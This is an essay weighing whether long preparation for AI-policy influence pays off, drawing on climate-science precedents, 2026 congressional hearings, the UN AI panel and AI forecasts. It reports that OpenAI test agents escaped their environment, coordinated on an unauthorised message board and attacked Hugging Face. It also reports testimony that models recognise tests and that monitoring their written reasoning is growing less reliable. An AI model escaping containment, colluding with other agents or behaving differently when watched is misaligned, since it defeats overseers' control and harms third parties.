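The first step of the argument is true of only a few people. Two of the fourteen scientists on the Charney panel and the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases later moved into leading policy posts. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* praises the people who kept working on the climate when there was little political will to act. They deserve the praise, but many who were just as persistent never got access to ministers.

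The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, one of the early starters, recalls in *A historic opportunity* that he joined a working group on how society and its institutions might respond to climate change, and soon afterwards wrote what may have been the first article proposing a programme of behavioural research on the subject. It appeared in 1981, the same year as Hansen's paper in *Science*. Rereading an excerpt from the group's report decades later, Fischhoff thought that all but its first sentence could have been written today. He had prepared early for a question that governments did come to face, but in 1988 the IPCC put a State Department official in charge of its working group on responses.

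The second step is about half right. Bolin and Hansen needed their expertise, but it did not set them apart from equally expert colleagues. Neither man was preparing for the role he eventually played, and very few people in the climate record became experts in order to have influence later, as the argument recommends.

That matters because a strategy can stop working when many people adopt it. In the mid-1970s, perhaps a hundred able scientists worked consistently on climate change. When the UN set up a scientific panel on AI, it had more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The candidates came from many fields, not just AI, but a newcomer to AI policy still has much more competition than Bolin had in 1957.

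Competition may at least be more open in AI governance. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) found that a very small group of scientists carries research into the policies of international organisations. Bodies such as the IPCC and the World Health Organization keep promoting these scientists by choosing them to write official assessments. AI governance had no such central body, so influence was spread more evenly but was also weaker.

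### The demand in 2026

The third step needs little forecasting because the demand already exists. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. The Associated Press reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, carried by Boston 25 News, that lawmakers also seemed to be responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, because he thought neither company was acting responsibly.

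Many politicians already know about advanced AI. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum post that argues against doing more research, counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control over AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, up from only a handful in early 2023. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in that month's elections.

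Governments, legislators and the UN called on a mixed group of people.

| Who | What for | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-chairing the UN's scientific panel on AI | Decades of AI research |
| Maria Ressa | Co-chairing the same panel | Journalism |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark | A private briefing for senators | Long careers in research |
| Ajeya Cotra | The same briefing | Investigating the Hugging Face incident |
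| Chris Painter | A Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | Running METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same hearing | Forecasting AI progress, formerly at OpenAI |
| Paul Ohm | The same hearing | A law professorship |
| Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | Briefing the UN Security Council | Running OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Jensen Huang | Questions from Congress about AI chips reaching China | Running Nvidia, which designs the chips |

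Bengio is the closest equivalent to Bolin. The UN's *Panel Members* calls him the world's most cited computer scientist, and he won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Hinton also had an outstanding research reputation long before senators worried about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders invited him, Tegmark and Cotra to brief both parties on 16 September (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Bengio and Hinton are the best evidence in 2026 for the argument from precedent, though they made their names in a field that few people then connected with politics.

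The other witnesses are weaker evidence for preparing over a long period. Nobody could have specialised in the Hugging Face incident before July, and testing AI models for dangerous behaviour barely existed as a job ten years ago. Ohm was useful because he knew the existing law. Hawley asked why AI developers should not pay for damage they cause, as other manufacturers do. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Ohm's view that existing laws might help in some cases.

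Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press. By contrast, no oil executive testified with Hansen in 1988. Running an AI company has become a route to advising governments, but very few people can take it, and it does not depend on being the best scientist.

Congress also calls company heads to account for what they have done. Altman declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session on 1 December. Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman told him that he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Such an appearance is not a sign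 of influence, so counting witnesses would exaggerate how much Congress wants expert advice.

Attention to AI has not yet produced much legislation. The September hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, but Congress did little to follow up, according to the Associated Press. The 1988 climate hearings had a similar result.

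Different people will also soon be choosing the witnesses, because Democrats won both houses in November and will take over the committees in January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work away from their committees. Hawley's Democratic successor may prefer different witnesses from the ones Hawley trusted.

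### A panel between two models

The UN's panel is supposed to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming, according to *UN assembles first global AI panel, tapping Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio* (AFP, in Malay Mail, 2026). The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms.

In one respect, the AI panel looks more like the six-member advisory group that the IPCC displaced, because its members are individuals serving in a personal capacity, not governments. But governments voted to create the panel, and its members come from every region, so developing countries have more reason to trust it than they had to trust the advisory group.

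Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like the UN's panel need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. The IPCC's history suggests that a panel of individuals will gain scientific credibility more easily than political legitimacy. Bengio's panel produced a preliminary report within five months of its appointment, which would be very hard if every government had to approve the text. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that clear evidence might come too late for governments to act on it. Verner Suomi made the same point about carbon dioxide in 1979.

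### Seven years, thirty-one years or two

The fourth step assumes that people have enough time to become experts before their advice matters most. Bolin had 31 years between starting work on the carbon cycle in 1957 and becoming chairman of the IPCC. Hansen had nearly seven between his 1981 paper and the 1988 hearing, but he had already spent several years on the work behind the paper.

Forecasts for AI differ by more than twenty years. Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought an intelligence explosion might well begin within a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI is demanding: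 AI must outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Bolin takes up the carbon cycle, 1957 | First chairman of the IPCC, 1988 | 31 |
| Hansen begins his global temperature record, about 1977 | Senate hearing, 1988 | About 11 |
| Hansen's paper in *Science*, August 1981 | Senate hearing, June 1988 | Nearly 7 |
| A beginner, end of 2026 | Even chance of automated AI research, end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | 2 |
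| A beginner, end of 2026 | Ten years after March 2025 (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | About 8 |
| A beginner, end of 2026 | Median forecast for AGI, 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | About 24 |

Suppose that a beginner needs five years to become useful, and that human advice stops mattering when the forecast comes true. If Kokotajlo's date is right, the beginner would finish training three years too late. An intelligence explosion beginning in 2035 would leave about three years to use the training, and AGI in 2050 would leave about nineteen. All three dates leave less time than Bolin had. The second assumption is too strong, since people may still want human advisers afterwards, but the calculation shows how much the value of long training depends on the forecast.

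The dates also mark different events. Climate scientists got their hearing in 1988, decades before most of the damage they expected. The AI forecasts give dates for what the technology will do, and governments are already asking for advice. So the period when advice is most useful may fall largely before the forecast date, which makes the comparison with Bolin even less favorable for someone starting now.

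AI in late 2026 is closer to climate science in 1988 than in 1957, so today's beginners are more like the people who took up climate research when it was already front-page news. Those people did not become as influential as Bolin, but they had plenty of work because the IPCC needed hundreds of scientists to write and review its reports. AI may offer similar work. The first terms on the UN's AI panel end in early 2029, and if governments keep the panel, they will have forty places to fill, in addition to any staff and reviewers it needs.

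Some useful preparation takes less than five years. An economist or a security specialist could probably learn enough about AI in a year to advise on their own subject, using the reputation they already had. Watson moved from ozone to climate this way.

### How long the knowledge lasts

Bolin could rely in 1988 on much of what he had learned about carbon dioxide in the 1950s. Researchers knew much more about the atmosphere by then, but the physics had stayed the same while they studied it.

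Every few months, AI companies change the systems that AI experts study. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the best models in early 2023 did little better than random guessing on difficult science questions, but two years later the best models outscored experts with doctorates. Over about the same period, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell by a factor of 500. An adviser who learned the facts thoroughly in 2023 and then stopped following the field would have misled a minister in 2025.

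Methods can go out of date too. Researchers have been able to check what an AI model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, but Kokotajlo told the senators that this is becoming less reliable. He also said that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests will soon provide almost no evidence about how they will behave in new situations. He may be too pessimistic, but a person who spends the next four years mastering today's tests may find that they are no longer useful.

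Knowledge of statistics, computer security, liability law and how inspectors verify a treaty should last longer than knowledge of current AI systems. Reputation can last longer still. Senators did not need Hinton to know the details of the newest model, and by 1988 Bolin had gained mostly contacts and a record of getting scientists to agree. For someone preparing now, the climate record supports working with many people and finishing difficult joint projects more than it supports memorising how current systems work.

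Automation could weaken even this. MacAskill and Moorhouse think machine learning researchers currently have a lot of influence through their choice of employer, and will lose most of it once AI can do their research. No climate scientist faced anything similar. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some politicians to be slow to trust advice from AI, and these politicians may want a person they know to explain it.

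### Expertise inside the companies

Hansen worked for the government, and his temperature record came mostly from weather stations run by public services, so a university scientist who doubted his result could check it. A few companies hold much of the important knowledge about advanced AI and decide how much outsiders may see.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a good example. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that METR took no payment for the work. The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They mainly examined one week of activity, although agents had been using such boards since May. Hawley complained that the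 researchers had been unable to question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. More years of study would not have given these skilled investigators more time at OpenAI.

The obvious way to learn more is to work for an AI company, but employees can't always say what they know, and listeners may suspect them of protecting their employer. Hansen had a mild version of this problem in 1989, when the White House budget office changed his testimony. He could still publish his science, while an AI company's employees may not be free to publish at all.

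Kokotajlo and Coxon got attention by publicly resigning after a short time at AI companies, whereas Hansen got it through years of measurements. Kokotajlo told the Senate that he had resigned from OpenAI partly so that he could speak more freely. Coxon had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for only three years. The limit of this route is that people who resign lose access to what the companies build next.

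Some members of the UN panel kept their jobs, including Joelle Barral at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Private money also made some governments suspicious of the climate advisers of the 1980s, although a financial tie does not show that a finding is wrong.

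Congress could make independent expertise more valuable by giving outside investigators a right to more information. At the September hearing, Kokotajlo asked for much greater transparency, and Painter wanted companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards. Several senators supported Painter. Until Congress requires this by law, anyone who wants to understand the most advanced systems has to join one of the companies that build them or rely on what those companies choose to release.
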